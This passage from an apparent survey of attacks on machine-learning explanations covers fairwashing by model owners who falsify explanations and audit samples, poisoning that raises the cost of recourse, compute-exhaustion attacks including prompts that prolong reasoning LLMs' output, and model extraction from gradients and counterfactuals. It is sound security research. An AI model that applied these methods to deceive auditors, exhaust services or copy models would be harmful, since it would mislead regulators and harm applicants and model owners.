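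They applied the method to age, gender, race or marital status in four datasets, including German Credit and COMPAS. It lowered the feature's apparent importance under six explanation methods, among them LIME and a gradient-based approximation of SHAP. In the census data, LIME ranked gender among the five most important features for about 4,000 people before retraining and about 29 after. Accuracy on new records fell by 2 to 6 percentage points, depending on the dataset and feature.

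Accuracy changed little, but the retrained networks gave different predictions from the originals for 7% to 19% of people. They did not become consistently more or less fair on six standard measures. Some may really have come to rely less on the sensitive feature, but Dimanov and colleagues found that the retrained networks were more accurate than networks trained with that feature held constant, which is evidence that they still used it.

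The same approach works on images. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) retrained three ImageNet classifiers so that their Grad-CAM heatmaps highlighted the edge of the picture instead of the object. The retraining succeeded for 82% to 97% of 10,000 test images and lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. Unlike an attack that alters a single input, one round of retraining falsified the explanations of images the owner had never seen.

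Heo and colleagues tested whether the new heatmaps might be correct because retraining had changed which pixels the networks used. They took a network retrained to hide its most important pixels and disturbed parts of the image in order of importance. The pixels highlighted by the original heatmap still mattered most to the retrained network, while those highlighted by the new heatmap mattered less than randomly chosen ones.

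Heo and colleagues attribute the weakness to the fact that many networks classify the same data almost equally well but have very different gradients, so the owner can choose among them. They also shifted the heatmaps of an adversarially trained network, although adversarial training protected heatmaps against altered inputs in the Karlsruhe experiments. SmoothGrad, which averages explanations, was harder to manipulate. Falsifying its explanations convincingly reduced top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct label is among the network's five highest-ranked labels, by about 10 percentage points.

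### Changing the data behind the explanation

Some explanations also depend on a dataset, which the owner often supplies. A partial dependence plot, for instance, averages the model's predictions over many records. Suppose debt harms applicants less the longer they have been in their job, so that the lender's score contains the term

−0.8 × debt × (1 − years)

In a dataset where years averages 0.5, the plot for debt has a slope of −0.4. If the lender gives the auditor records where years averages 0.9, the slope shrinks to −0.08, and debt appears almost irrelevant. The lender has not changed the model or any applicant's debt. This trick would not work on the original linear formula, because its slope is −0.8 in every dataset.

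Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek (2021), in *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*, automated the search for misleading data. In one experiment, they plotted the effect of age in a model that predicted heart attacks from 13 features. By altering only blood pressure and maximum heart rate, they could make the predicted risk appear either to rise or to fall with age. The altered data looked much like the original. In another test, they hid the model's dependence on sex. More complex models were generally easier to misrepresent, although random forests were fairly resistant. Baniecki and colleagues assume that the auditor has no access to the original data, but an auditor with an independent sample could redraw the plot.

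SHAP has the same weakness because it compares each person with a background dataset. Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues showed in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2022) that an owner can exploit this using only genuine records. In their scenario, an auditor sees the model's scores for everyone in the company's data and finds that men do better than women. The company claims that legitimate features explain the gap. To check this, the auditor uses SHAP to divide the gap among the features, but the company provides only a sample of the full records, for privacy reasons.

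The company picks the women at random but chooses the men carefully. It gives each man j a weight ωⱼ, which determines his chance of selection, and minimises

± Σ ωⱼ φⱼ + λ × W

where φⱼ is gender's average SHAP value when man j serves as the comparison, and the sign makes the original sum positive. W measures how much the selected men's scores differ from those of all the men, and λ sets how closely they must match. A small W keeps the sample from looking suspicious. The contributions still have to add up to the gap, so the blame moves from gender to other features.

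Laberge and colleagues made 46 attacks on four datasets, using samples of 200 people. The typical attack reduced the sensitive feature's apparent importance by about 90% on two datasets and about 50% on the others. The auditor compared the scores in the sample with those in the full data, using two standard statistical tests with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. The tests consistently missed the manipulation, although they reliably caught an earlier attack that did less to keep the altered background data looking realistic.

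The company knew the tests and rejected any weighting that they would detect too often, so the result does not show that every test would fail. Auditors who drew the sample themselves would prevent the attack, but they would need access to the company's full records.

Owners may also try to manipulate audits of a system's decisions. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) studies how they could alter audit datasets to meet a fairness standard, and which statistical tests might reveal the changes. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) has the auditor look for inconsistencies between different sources of data about the same system. In tests on census data, this method caught 80% of manipulations that changed decisions at random, but only 57% of those that shifted people's scores.

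### Inventing a reason for each applicant

An owner who writes the explanations can falsify them without any of these techniques. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare such an owner to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but tells them it is because of their shoes.

They describe a general method in which the owner makes a discriminatory decision about an applicant, then builds a second model that ignores the forbidden features but reaches the same decision for that applicant. The owner gives the applicant an explanation of the second model. For the woman the lender refused, that model might refuse everyone with a debt above 0.35. Her debt is 0.4, so the explanation is consistent with everything she can check.

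There is always a model that ignores the forbidden features and produces the decision the owner wants. If a model that ignores gender would approve an applicant, reversing all of its decisions gives a model that also ignores gender but refuses her. Exactly half of all possible models without the forbidden features therefore produce the owner's decision. Le Merrer and Trédan conclude that nobody can detect the deception from a single explanation.

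Comparing two applicants can expose a false explanation. If a bank tells a woman it rejected her because of her debt, but lends to a man with the same income, debt and years in the job, debt cannot be the real reason. Le Merrer and Trédan call two such applicants an incoherent pair. They prove that every model that uses a forbidden feature has at least one such pair, but finding it is difficult. They trained 30 neural networks on the German Credit dataset and treated four features as forbidden: employment, age, foreign status, and combined sex and marital status. When they replaced all four with another applicant's values, the decision changed only 4.25% of the time. They estimate that a user would have to test 160 pairs to be 99% confident of finding an incoherent one. For sex and marital status alone, the number rises to 2,555.

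A regulator with unlimited queries could easily submit 2,555 pairs of applications, but a refused applicant could hardly do so, and the owner could block any applicant who tried. The paired applications would also look realistic, which should make it difficult for a model like Slack's to detect the test. But finding no incoherent pair does not prove that a model is fair. The model might, for instance, infer an applicant's gender from other features, which stay the same within each pair.

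Paired tests compare decisions and do not rely on explanations. The review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites a proof that fairwashing is possible even when the model's predictions are public, if the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations instead of inspecting the model.

### Proving how an explanation was computed

Le Merrer and Trédan suggest cryptography as one way to make explanations trustworthy. *ExpProof* (2025) applies this idea to LIME with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone verify a statement without learning the secret behind it. The lender could keep its weights confidential and still prove that it followed the rules.

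1. Before accepting any applications, the lender publishes cryptographic commitments to the model's weights and to a random number. These work like sealed envelopes, hiding the contents but preventing the lender from changing them later.
2. When an application arrives, the lender runs the model, generates LIME's artificial inputs under publicly stated settings, and calculates the explanation.
3. The applicant receives the decision, the explanation and a proof. The proof shows that the decision came from the committed weights and that the explanation is a valid LIME result for the same model.

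This would stop the lender from inventing a new model for each applicant, because every explanation would have to describe the model that made the decision. A similar commitment to a background dataset would prevent the lender from changing it later, but not from choosing a biased one at the start.

The proof would not stop Slack's attack, because the deception is in the model itself. The owner can commit to a model that behaves differently on real inputs than on LIME's perturbed ones, and still calculate every LIME explanation correctly. Retrained networks like Dimanov's would pass for the same reason.

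Detecting these attacks requires access to more than the explanations. An auditor who could inspect the lender's code might find the part that recognises artificial inputs. A retrained network is harder to expose because it has no such part. Heo and colleagues argue that an auditor would need the original model or the training data to tell that the network's explanations had changed. An auditor with the training data could train a new network and see whether its explanations gave gender the same low importance.

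## What does an availability attack on explanations look like?

An attacker might deny people usable explanations by ruining the underlying model, by making the changes that explanations recommend too difficult to carry out, or by making explanations too slow or expensive to compute. Researchers have studied these attacks far less than attacks that produce false explanations. The experiments on explanations themselves concern the recommended changes, and the rest of the evidence comes from attacks on machine learning in general.

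### Poisoning for maximum error

The best-known availability attack on machine learning poisons the training data to make the model as inaccurate as possible. Biggio and Roli express it as two nested optimisation problems:

choose D′ to maximise L(D_val, w\*)

where w\* is the w that minimises ℒ(D_tr ∪ D′, w)

The second line describes ordinary training, in which the owner fits the model's parameters w to all the records, genuine (D_tr) and false (D′), without knowing that any are false. In the first line, the attacker looks for the false records that make the trained model do worst on a set of clean records, D_val.

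Suppose the lender keeps its three weights and re-estimates only the constant, −0.1, from past loans. It gives each past borrower a target score based on how well they repaid, and sets the constant to the average gap between the target and the weighted sum of the borrower's features. This choice minimises the squared error. If a share p of the records is false and each false record has a gap of r, the new constant is

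(1 − p) × (−0.1) + p × r

The error on clean records grows as the constant moves away from −0.1, so the attacker wants to move it as far as possible. This takes either a few extreme records or many plausible ones. To reach −0.4 with a tenth of the records, the attacker needs r = −3.1, an implausibly bad repayment history. If the lender rejects any record with a gap below −1, the attacker needs a third of the records to reach −0.4.

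Most models have no such formula, and an attacker may have to retrain the model to test each candidate record. Papernot and colleagues conclude that searching for effective poisoned records takes a lot of computation. For simpler models, the attacker can replace the training problem with the mathematical conditions that its solution must meet, and use these to calculate how each false record affects the error. Biggio and Roli consider this impractical for deep networks and describe an alternative that works backwards through the steps of training.

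An attacker who controls the whole dataset can use a cruder method, described by Li, Xie and colleagues (2023) in *A Survey of Robustness and Safety of 2D and 3D Deep Learning*. The attacker adds easily separable noise to the training images, matched to their labels. The network learns to recognise the noise instead of the objects, so its accuracy on clean images is low.

### Correct explanations of a ruined model

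If poisoning changed the lender's weight for debt from −0.8 to +0.8, the lender would favour applicants with large debts. A gradient or a counterfactual would correctly show that more debt improves the score. The explanation would pass a faithfulness test because it matches the model, but it would be useless to an applicant who wanted sensible advice.

The explanation would still be useful to a developer, who would see immediately that debt had the wrong sign. The lender would probably also notice the fall in accuracy. The loss of useful explanations is therefore a side effect of an attack on the model, and the usual defences against poisoning apply. A backdoor can be more selective. The one by Noppel and colleagues produces random, uninformative explanations only for inputs with the trigger.

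### Putting recourse out of reach

Poisoning can also target the counterfactuals that a whole population receives. In the lender's case, suppose poisoning has moved the constant from −0.1 to −0.4. The refused applicant's score falls from −0.18 to −0.48. The reduction in debt needed for approval rises from 0.225 to 0.6, which is all the debt the applicant has. Raising income alone no longer works, because it would have to reach 1.3 on a scale that ends at 1. A similar applicant with an income of 0.4 instead of 0.5 would be refused even with no debt.

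The lender's other explanations, the gradient and the contributions measured from zero, would not reveal the change because neither depends on the constant.

*The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations* (Artelt, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) studies attacks of this kind. It defines the cost of recourse as the effort of making the recommended changes, measured by adding up the sizes of the changes in all features. The attacker tries to raise the average cost for one person, a subgroup or everyone with an unfavourable prediction, ideally using few, realistic false records and keeping the model accurate.

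The attacker can add training records but does not alter existing ones. The attack requires the model's predictions and a method for generating counterfactuals, but no knowledge of the model's internals. The attacker takes refused cases near the decision boundary and finds the changes that would get them approved, then adds records with those changes or larger ones, labelled as refusals. When the owner retrains the model, the boundary moves away from the people who were refused.

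Artelt and colleagues proved that poisoning works in two simple cases. The first is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the most similar training record. Adding one false record at the point on the boundary closest to the targeted person increases how much that person must change to be accepted. The second is a linear support vector machine trained on data it can separate perfectly. Adding false refusals inside its margin, the empty strip between the two classes, increases how much everyone refused must change.

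They then tested the attack on German Credit, Communities and Crime, and a dataset of 442 diabetes patients, using three types of classifier and four methods of generating counterfactuals. The simplest method returns the closest training record with the desired outcome, and DiCE produces several varied counterfactuals. FACE and a method guided by prototypes (typical examples) favour plausible counterfactuals. The table gives the median increase in the cost of recourse on German Credit, with the amount of poison used against each method.

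| Classifier | Closest record (10% poison) | DiCE (10%) | FACE (40%) | Prototypes (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 4.94 | 7.59 | −0.91 | 8.33 |
| Random forest | 3.56 | 4.90 | 2.35 | 6.05 |
| Neural network | 1.06 | 1.93 | 2.36 | 0.38 |

Across the three datasets, the cost rose in 33 of 36 combinations of dataset, classifier and method. All three exceptions involved FACE, which Artelt and colleagues think may require a different attack.

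Artelt and colleagues also poisoned records from only one protected group, defined by sex or race, to widen the difference in cost between groups. The gap grew in 35 of 36 combinations, but sometimes by almost nothing, and the attack often needed more poisoned data, up to 50%. They attribute this to the groups having similar data, which makes it hard to move the boundary for only one of them. Attacks on individuals required rerunning the poisoning for each person, so they tested these only on a neural network with the diabetes data.

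The classifiers became less accurate as the amount of poison increased, especially when the attack targeted everyone. An attack that moves the closest counterfactual farther away must change some predictions, because the point that used to be the nearest approval must now be a refusal. The typical successful applicant from the first section, who scored +0.04, would now score −0.26, and the lender would probably notice that it was approving fewer people. A more flexible model could confine the change to a region with few real applicants, where it would be harder to notice.

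These experiments measured how much the cost of recourse rose, not how many people were left without a feasible way to change the outcome. They are good evidence that poisoning makes counterfactuals less useful across a population, but weaker evidence that it can deny people recourse altogether.

### The cost of computing explanations

An attacker can also exploit the amount of computation that explanations require. Exact SHAP values require 2ᵈ evaluations, one for every subset of the d features, so each extra feature doubles the number of evaluations. The times below assume one millisecond per evaluation.

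| Features | Evaluations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.008 seconds |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 second |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 17 minutes |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 12 days |

The actual number of predictions can be higher, because each evaluation is an average over background records. With 100 records, each subset takes 100 predictions. The lender could avoid these calculations by using a shortcut for linear formulas, but most models have no such shortcut.

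Kernel SHAP therefore samples the subsets. If it uses 1,000 subsets and 100 background records, one explanation takes 100,000 predictions, however many features there are. Using fewer samples saves time but makes the explanation less reliable. With simple random sampling, halving the error takes four times as many samples.

Gradient explanations take much less computation, but SmoothGrad and integrated gradients multiply the computing time by the number of samples, as *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations* (2020) notes. *False Sense of Security* (2023) measured the time per explanation for classifiers that detect domain names generated by malware. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients were about ten times slower than most of the other methods because they needed more memory and had to process the data in smaller batches. They were still fast enough not to delay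 an expert's work.

That result applies to normal use. An attacker could send many requests at once, each of which takes far more computation to answer than to submit. If the lender explains each decision using LIME with 5,000 samples, 100 requests require 500,000 extra predictions. An attacker could therefore overload this service with far fewer requests than a service that returned only decisions.

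### Inputs that take longer to process

Some inputs also make a neural network use more energy or take longer for each prediction. *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduced inputs designed to maximise either one. These inputs exploit the gap between the average and the worst case for inputs of the same size.

Language models have a large gap because they split text into pieces called tokens, and unfamiliar text produces more of them. In one of Shumailov and colleagues' examples, one typing error in a 16-letter word raises the count from four tokens to seven. A sponge example may also cause a longer output, which requires more passes through the network. Image classifiers usually perform a fixed number of operations, but some hardware saves energy by skipping multiplications by zero, and a sponge image leaves fewer of these to skip.

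Sponge examples made language models use up to about 30 times as much energy and time. Image classifiers used only 1% to 3% more energy. In a test on Microsoft's Azure translation service, a 50-character input raised the response time from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. Shumailov and colleagues found such inputs without knowing how the service worked, using a genetic algorithm that repeatedly combined and altered the slowest inputs found so far. Inputs developed on one translation model also slowed others, but typically by a factor of only two or three.

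An attacker can plant a similar weakness during training. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, report that this can cancel almost all the benefit of energy-saving hardware. Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Latency Attacks*, tested the attack on two networks and two datasets and found much smaller effects, with average energy use rising by 0.6% to 2.4%.

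The amount of computation that sponge examples would add to explanations depends on the model and the explanation method. If a network takes the same time for every input and LIME always uses 5,000 samples, an attacker gains very little from a special input. But if an input to a language model takes 30 times as much computation as normal, explaining it with 5,000 samples could take as much computation as 150,000 ordinary predictions. This is an upper estimate, because LIME removes words from the text and might remove those that cause the delay.

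Counterfactual searches may be more vulnerable, since many continue until they find an answer. A search could take much longer for an applicant far from the decision boundary than for one close to it. Poisoning of the kind that Artelt and colleagues studied might therefore slow the searches as well as make their results less useful, but the experiments did not measure search time.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, offer a closer precedent. Users may read these steps as an explanation, although they do not necessarily show how the model reached its answer. *ReasoningBomb* (2026) describes an attacker who looks for prompts that maximise

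κ × (L_in + L_reasoning + L_out)

where the L terms are the lengths of the prompt, the reasoning and the answer, and κ is the cost per token. The attacker is an ordinary subscriber who pays a fixed fee. *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (2025) adds a case in which the user is innocent. Their automated system processes a text that somebody else has written to prolong the reasoning, and the user pays for the extra computation.

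### Why there is so little evidence

Research on attacks that waste computation began late. In 2017, Biggio and Roli's table of attacks listed none on availability at test time, and Shumailov and colleagues later believed theirs was the first denial-of-service attack on the machine learning components of a system. In 2023, Li and colleagues still described security research on deep learning as focused on confidentiality and integrity. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues list 25 papers on attacks that raise energy use or computing time, but none targets explanations, and published tests on explanation services are hard to find.

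One reason is that availability, as Papernot and colleagues argue, is a property of a whole system and not of a model in isolation. Their table of attacks on finished models has no column for availability. A researcher can test whether an explanation is false with just a model and an explanation method, but testing whether people can still get explanations also requires a realistic service, with its servers, queues and usage limits. Response times are also hard to interpret because they depend partly on the network and the server.

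The harm may also seem less urgent than that of a delayed prediction, since a refused applicant can wait a day for an explanation but a self-driving car needs its predictions immediately. But a delay could matter to a loan officer with an applicant at the desk, or to a security analyst deciding whether an alarm is real.

### Filtering the data and training robustly

Biggio and Roli reason that poisoned records must differ from the rest of the data, or they would have no effect. A defender can therefore look for outliers and remove them. In the lender example, a filter would easily find records with a gap of −3.1.

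To defend recourse against poisoning, Artelt and colleagues tried to filter out the false records with two standard outlier detectors, isolation forest and local outlier factor. Both found a smaller share of the false records than random guessing would have. The attack places its records close to genuine refused cases, so they do not look unusual.

Robust training limits the influence of any one record instead of trying to identify the false ones. If the lender set its constant to the median gap instead of the average, making a false record more extreme would have no further effect. Even if a third of the records were false and lay below all the genuine ones, the median would fall only to the 25th percentile of the genuine gaps. Biggio and Roli recommend methods based on this principle, but Artelt and colleagues did not test them, leaving defences to future work.

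Another partial defence may be to require plausible counterfactuals, which Artelt and colleagues suggest may be more stable. In their experiments, the attack on everyone required 40% poison against FACE and 20% against the prototype method, compared with 10% against the other two methods. An owner could also recalculate the cost of recourse for the same past applicants each time it retrains the model, and investigate any sudden increase.

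### Limiting the computation

Rate limits restrict how many requests a user can send, but Shumailov and colleagues consider them insufficient because sponge examples make each request take more computation without adding requests. The *ReasoningBomb* attacker likewise stays within the service's message quota. Rate limits could still slow the search for sponge examples, since the experiments on Azure took around 200,000 queries. For explanations, a limit on each user's total computation would be more effective, because it would count a LIME request as thousands of predictions.

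Caching stores answers so that the service does not have to compute them again. When Shumailov and colleagues repeated slow inputs on Azure, the service often responded quickly, which they attributed to caching. The genetic algorithm still found new slow inputs, so caching did not stop the attack. A lender could cache explanations too, but an attacker could avoid the cached ones by slightly changing the declared income.

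Shumailov and colleagues propose measuring the time or energy that normal inputs take and stopping any request that exceeds a set threshold. They did not test this defence. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) also recommends thresholds and switching to simpler processing under heavy load. An explanation service could do this by using fewer samples or returning a gradient instead of SHAP values. It could also run explanations on separate computers so that a flood of requests would not delay the model's decisions.

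Stopping every long counterfactual search limits the damage to the lender's service, but this threshold can also harm legitimate users. The applicants farthest from approval may get no explanation, even when nobody is attacking.

Other defences have had limited success. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues found only one designed specifically for attacks on energy and response time. It filters images before the network processes them, and works against one attack on networks that can stop early once their confidence is high enough. Its effect on other attacks is unknown. The researchers also report that adversarial training, compression and limits on the network's internal values did not substantially weaken attacks on energy-saving hardware without lowering accuracy. Any defence must also use less energy and time than the attack would, which is difficult if it checks every request.

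## How do explanations help an attacker copy a model?

Model extraction is an attack on confidentiality in which the attacker queries a model with chosen inputs and uses the replies to calculate or train a copy of it. Predictions alone are enough, but explanations reveal more about the model per query, so the attacker usually needs fewer queries.

Researchers judge a surrogate by its fidelity, which is how often it agrees with the target, and its accuracy, which is how often it gives the right answer. Two models that sort people into two classes with 85% accuracy might agree on only 70% of inputs, if they never make a mistake on the same input. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, match these measures to the attacker's motive. A thief who wants to sell a rival service needs accuracy, while someone studying the model to attack it needs fidelity.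 The strictest standard is functional equivalence, which requires the same prediction for every possible input. Researchers also count queries, because more queries raise the cost of the attack and the risk of detection.

### One gradient from the lender

Suppose a rival submits the refused applicant's values, (0.5, 0.6, 0.5), and the lender replies with a gradient explanation. The reply contains the weights 0.6, −0.8 and 0.2. If it also includes the score of −0.18, the rival can work out the constant:

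−0.18 − (0.6 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5) = −0.1

One query has revealed the whole formula. Converting the score to a probability would not hide it. The usual conversion, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), gives 0.455 for this applicant. The gradient of p is p(1 − p) times the weights, or about (0.149, −0.198, 0.050). The rival knows p, so they can calculate that p(1 − p) is 0.248 and divide the gradient by it to recover the weights.

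If the lender returned only the decision and the gradient, the rival would learn the weights but not the constant. A refusal would show that the constant is below 0.08, and further applications could narrow the range.

The rival could also copy the formula from scores alone, using four queries. An applicant with zero for every feature scores −0.1, and raising one feature at a time to 1 changes the score by that feature's weight. The gradient saves three queries here, and it saves more when a model has more features. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a one-layer network for 784-pixel images, which takes 784 ordinary queries to copy but only one with a gradient.

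### Gradients of neural networks

Milli and colleagues extended this result to two-layer ReLU networks of the form

f(x) = Σ wᵢ × max(Aᵢ · x, 0)

Each of the h hidden units applies ReLU to a weighted sum of the inputs, Aᵢ · x, so it is active on one side of a flat boundary and inactive on the other. These boundaries divide the input space into regions where the network is linear, so its gradient is constant within each region.

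When an input crosses one unit's boundary, the gradient jumps by that unit's weights. Take the network

f(x) = 3 max(x₁, 0) − 2 max(x₂, 0)

The network's gradient is (3, 0) when only x₁ is positive and (3, −2) when both inputs are. The difference, (0, −2), is the second unit's contribution. To find such jumps in the gradient, the attacker picks a random line through the input space and repeatedly halves the interval in which the gradient changes. A random line almost certainly crosses every unit's boundary, so the search can find them all. The attacker can't tell from the size of a jump which side of the boundary the unit is active on, so they work this out from the network's predictions at 2h further points.

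Milli and colleagues proved that this method recovers an equivalent network with high probability, using a number of queries proportional to h log h, where h is the number of hidden units. The size of the input does not affect the number of queries, because a larger input also means a longer gradient. For example, a network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden units has 78,500 parameters, and each gradient gives the attacker 784 numbers instead of the single number in a score. The proof requires the units' weight vectors to be linearly independent, which rules out networks with more hidden units than inputs, and it does not cover deeper networks.

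Milli and colleagues trained a surrogate to match the target model's gradients as well as its predictions. They tested it on a convolutional network that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The surrogate reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries for a surrogate trained on predictions alone. On CIFAR-10, copying the same kind of network took 100 gradient queries instead of 10,000. For the larger networks VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the number of queries by a smaller factor of about ten.

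The attacker did not need to know the type of network, although gradients helped less when the surrogate was simpler than the target. Gradients gave almost no benefit when a ResNet-18 surrogate copied a VGG11 network. The attacker did not need real images either. When Milli and colleagues submitted random noise to the digit classifier, a surrogate trained on 10 gradient queries reached 84% accuracy, while one trained on 10,000 ordinary queries reached 71%.

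An attacker without suitable images can also train a second network, called a generator, to produce them. Training the generator requires knowing how the target's output responds to each pixel. Attacks with access only to predictions estimate this from many slightly different queries, but a gradient explanation supplies it directly. The 2026 survey by Oksuz and colleagues describes MEGEX, an attack that uses gradients this way. On CIFAR-10, MEGEX reached 81% accuracy with 2.5 million queries, while its baseline needed 20 million. With 20 million queries, MEGEX reached 92%. Even with gradients, the attack took so many queries that an ordinary usage limit might stop it.

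### Why a counterfactual reveals the decision boundary

A counterfactual shows where the decision boundary is, while a refusal shows only that the applicant is on the wrong side of it. If the lender uses straight-line distance, the nearest point to the refused applicant where approval begins is about (0.604, 0.462, 0.535). The shortest route to a flat boundary meets it at right angles, so the recommended changes, (0.104, −0.138, 0.035), are proportional to the model's weights. The changes and the point together determine the entire boundary, so a rival could use this one counterfactual to reproduce every decision, though not the scores.

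With the distance that Wachter and colleagues suggested, the counterfactual might only lower debt to 0.375, which would reveal a single point on the boundary. Three such points from different applicants would generally be enough to recover the boundary, because three points define a plane.

Most models have curved boundaries, so the attacker has to train a surrogate. Aïvodji and colleagues did this for neural networks trained on three datasets. They submitted up to 1,000 records, received a counterfactual for each, and trained the surrogate on the records and counterfactuals. The table shows the surrogate's fidelity on the Adult census data when the attacker did not know the network's architecture.

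| What the attacker knew about the data | 100 queries | 250 queries | 500 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full distribution | 89.0% | 92.2% | 93.4% | 94.9% |
| The distribution of each feature separately | 86.2% | 90.0% | 92.1% | 93.5% |
| Nothing about the distribution | 81.6% | 83.4% | 84.6% | 84.6% |

The attacker reached about 93% fidelity with 1,000 queries, knowing only how each feature was distributed. Knowing the model's architecture made little difference. Fidelity rose further when the service returned several varied counterfactuals for each query, as services often do to give people a choice.

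A surrogate trained on predictions alone reached only 81% fidelity, even with 8,059 queries and full knowledge of the distribution. But it may have predicted a low income for nearly everyone, since its 76% accuracy was about the share of people in the dataset with incomes of $50,000 or less. If so, it is a weak baseline, and the attacker's 85% fidelity without knowing the distribution is only a modest improvement on a useless copy. Counterfactuals help avoid this problem because each one belongs to the opposite class from the original record, which balances the training data.

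### A counterfactual of the counterfactual

Training on records and their counterfactuals can put the surrogate's boundary in the wrong place. Wang, Qian and Miao (2022) point out in *DualCF* that a counterfactual is close to the target model's boundary, while the original record may be far from it. A surrogate tends to draw its boundary about halfway between the two. If the lender's method returned a counterfactual with a score of +0.05 for the applicant who scored −0.18, the halfway point would be −0.065. The surrogate would then approve some applicants the lender refuses, and the error would be larger for applicants with lower scores.

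In DualCF, the attacker submits the counterfactual as a new query and asks for its counterfactual. This second counterfactual is back on the original side of the boundary, but close to it. The attacker trains the surrogate on the two counterfactuals and can leave out the original record. In the lender's case, suppose each counterfactual goes just far enough past the boundary for a score of 0.05 on the other side.

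| Point | Income | Debt | Years | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.500 | −0.18 |
| Counterfactual | 0.633 | 0.423 | 0.544 | +0.05 |
| Counterfactual of the counterfactual | 0.575 | 0.500 | 0.525 | −0.05 |
| Midpoint of the two counterfactuals | 0.604 | 0.462 | 0.535 | 0 |

The midpoint between the two counterfactuals is exactly on the boundary, and the line connecting them has the direction of the weights. Wang and colleagues used this argument to prove that one pair is enough to copy any linear classifier's decisions, provided the method finds the best counterfactuals. They could not extend the proof to nonlinear models.

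The evidence for DualCF on neural networks comes from experiments with two synthetic datasets and three real ones about credit and house prices. With few queries, DualCF had higher average fidelity than training on records and single counterfactuals, which did better than training on predictions alone. DualCF's results also varied less between runs. The differences shrank as the number of queries increased, because an attacker with enough predictions can train a good surrogate without explanations.

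### Copying a decision tree exactly

A decision tree splits inputs by comparing one feature at a time with a threshold, so its boundaries run parallel to the axes. For example, the lender's tree might approve applicants with a debt of at most 0.4 and an income above 0.3. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, showed how to recover such a model exactly.

1. The attacker submits the centre of the whole range, an income of 0.5 and a debt of 0.5. The lender refuses, and the closest counterfactual has a debt of 0.4, which reveals the first threshold.
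2. The attacker divides the range at that threshold and submits the centre of the part with higher debts. The lender refuses again, and no counterfactual exists within this part, so the tree must refuse everyone in it.
3. The attacker submits the centre of the part with lower debts, an income of 0.5 and a debt of 0.2. The lender approves, and the closest counterfactual has an income of 0.3, which reveals the second threshold.
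4. The attacker divides this part at an income of 0.3 and submits the centre of each half. Neither half contains a counterfactual, so the copy is complete after five queries.

If a region has no counterfactual, it contains no further boundaries. The attacker can therefore tell when the copy is exact, which is impossible from fidelity on a test sample alone. An attacker who runs out of queries before then still has an approximate copy.

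The number of queries can grow quickly. With ten thresholds on each of three features, a tree could divide the inputs into 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 boxes, and the method could need 2,661 queries. Someone who already knew the tree might confirm it with as few as 61. Khouna and colleagues proved that no other method that divides the inputs this way has a lower worst-case ratio between these two query counts.

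In experiments on decision trees, the attack took orders of magnitude fewer queries than PathFinding, an older exact attack. It also recovered random forests trained on the COMPAS data. The number of queries grew more slowly than the size of the forest, probably because many of its trees were redundant.

The attack requires a service that always returns the closest possible counterfactual and lets the user restrict the search to a chosen region. Many services would do neither. But approximate counterfactuals are not necessarily safer. When Khouna and colleagues trained surrogates with the earlier methods, DiCE's approximate counterfactuals produced higher fidelity than optimal ones because they were more varied.

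### Attributions as a guide

LIME and SHAP explanations can help an attacker choose which queries to make next, although they do not reveal the model's parameters or a point on its boundary. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2023), in *AUTOLYCUS*, used them to copy simple models such as decision trees and logistic regressions. In one example, a crop recommendation model classified a sample with a humidity of 91.71, and LIME listed humidity as an important feature with a threshold near 88.5. The attacker then submitted the same sample with a humidity of 88.49, just past the threshold. SHAP gives no thresholds, so the attacker changes the most important features by a fixed amount. The attacker repeats this process with each new sample and trains a surrogate model on the results.

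On the Iris dataset of 150 flowers, AUTOLYCUS copied a decision tree's predictions perfectly with 10 queries, compared with 246 for PathFinding. For a tree trained on the Adult data, AUTOLYCUS reached a fidelity of 93.7% with 1,000 queries, while PathFinding needed 18,323 for an exact copy. More complex trees required a larger and more varied set of starting records.

AUTOLYCUS did not work on images because, according to the 2026 survey, pixel-level LIME and SHAP explanations were not informative enough to guide it. This is probably because a single pixel rarely affects the prediction much, whereas a single feature in a table often does.

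Explanations of images can still help if the attacker trains a surrogate to reproduce them along with the target's predictions. DTMEA, an attack described in the survey, does this. Compared with training on predictions alone, it raised accuracy by 1.25 percentage points on MNIST and 9.25 points on CIFAR-10. The surrogate learns which parts of an image the target relies on, which seems to help more when the images are harder to classify.

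### How much does the explanation add?

An attack that uses explanations may succeed for other reasons, such as a better choice of queries. Oksuz and colleagues therefore recommend measuring marginal leakage, the attacker's success with the explanation minus their success without it:

marginal leakage = M(o, e, K, Q) − M(o, K, Q)

M is a measure of success, such as fidelity, o is the prediction, e is the explanation, K is whatever else the attacker knows, and Q is the number of queries. Everything except e must stay the same.

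A gradient's marginal leakage depends on what the service already reveals. If the lender returns scores and the rival has four queries, the marginal leakage is zero, because the rival can copy the formula either way. If the rival has only one query, or the lender returns decisions instead of scores, the gradient helps the rival a lot. Researchers can also compare how many queries the attacker needs for the same success with and without the explanation, as in several rows of this table.

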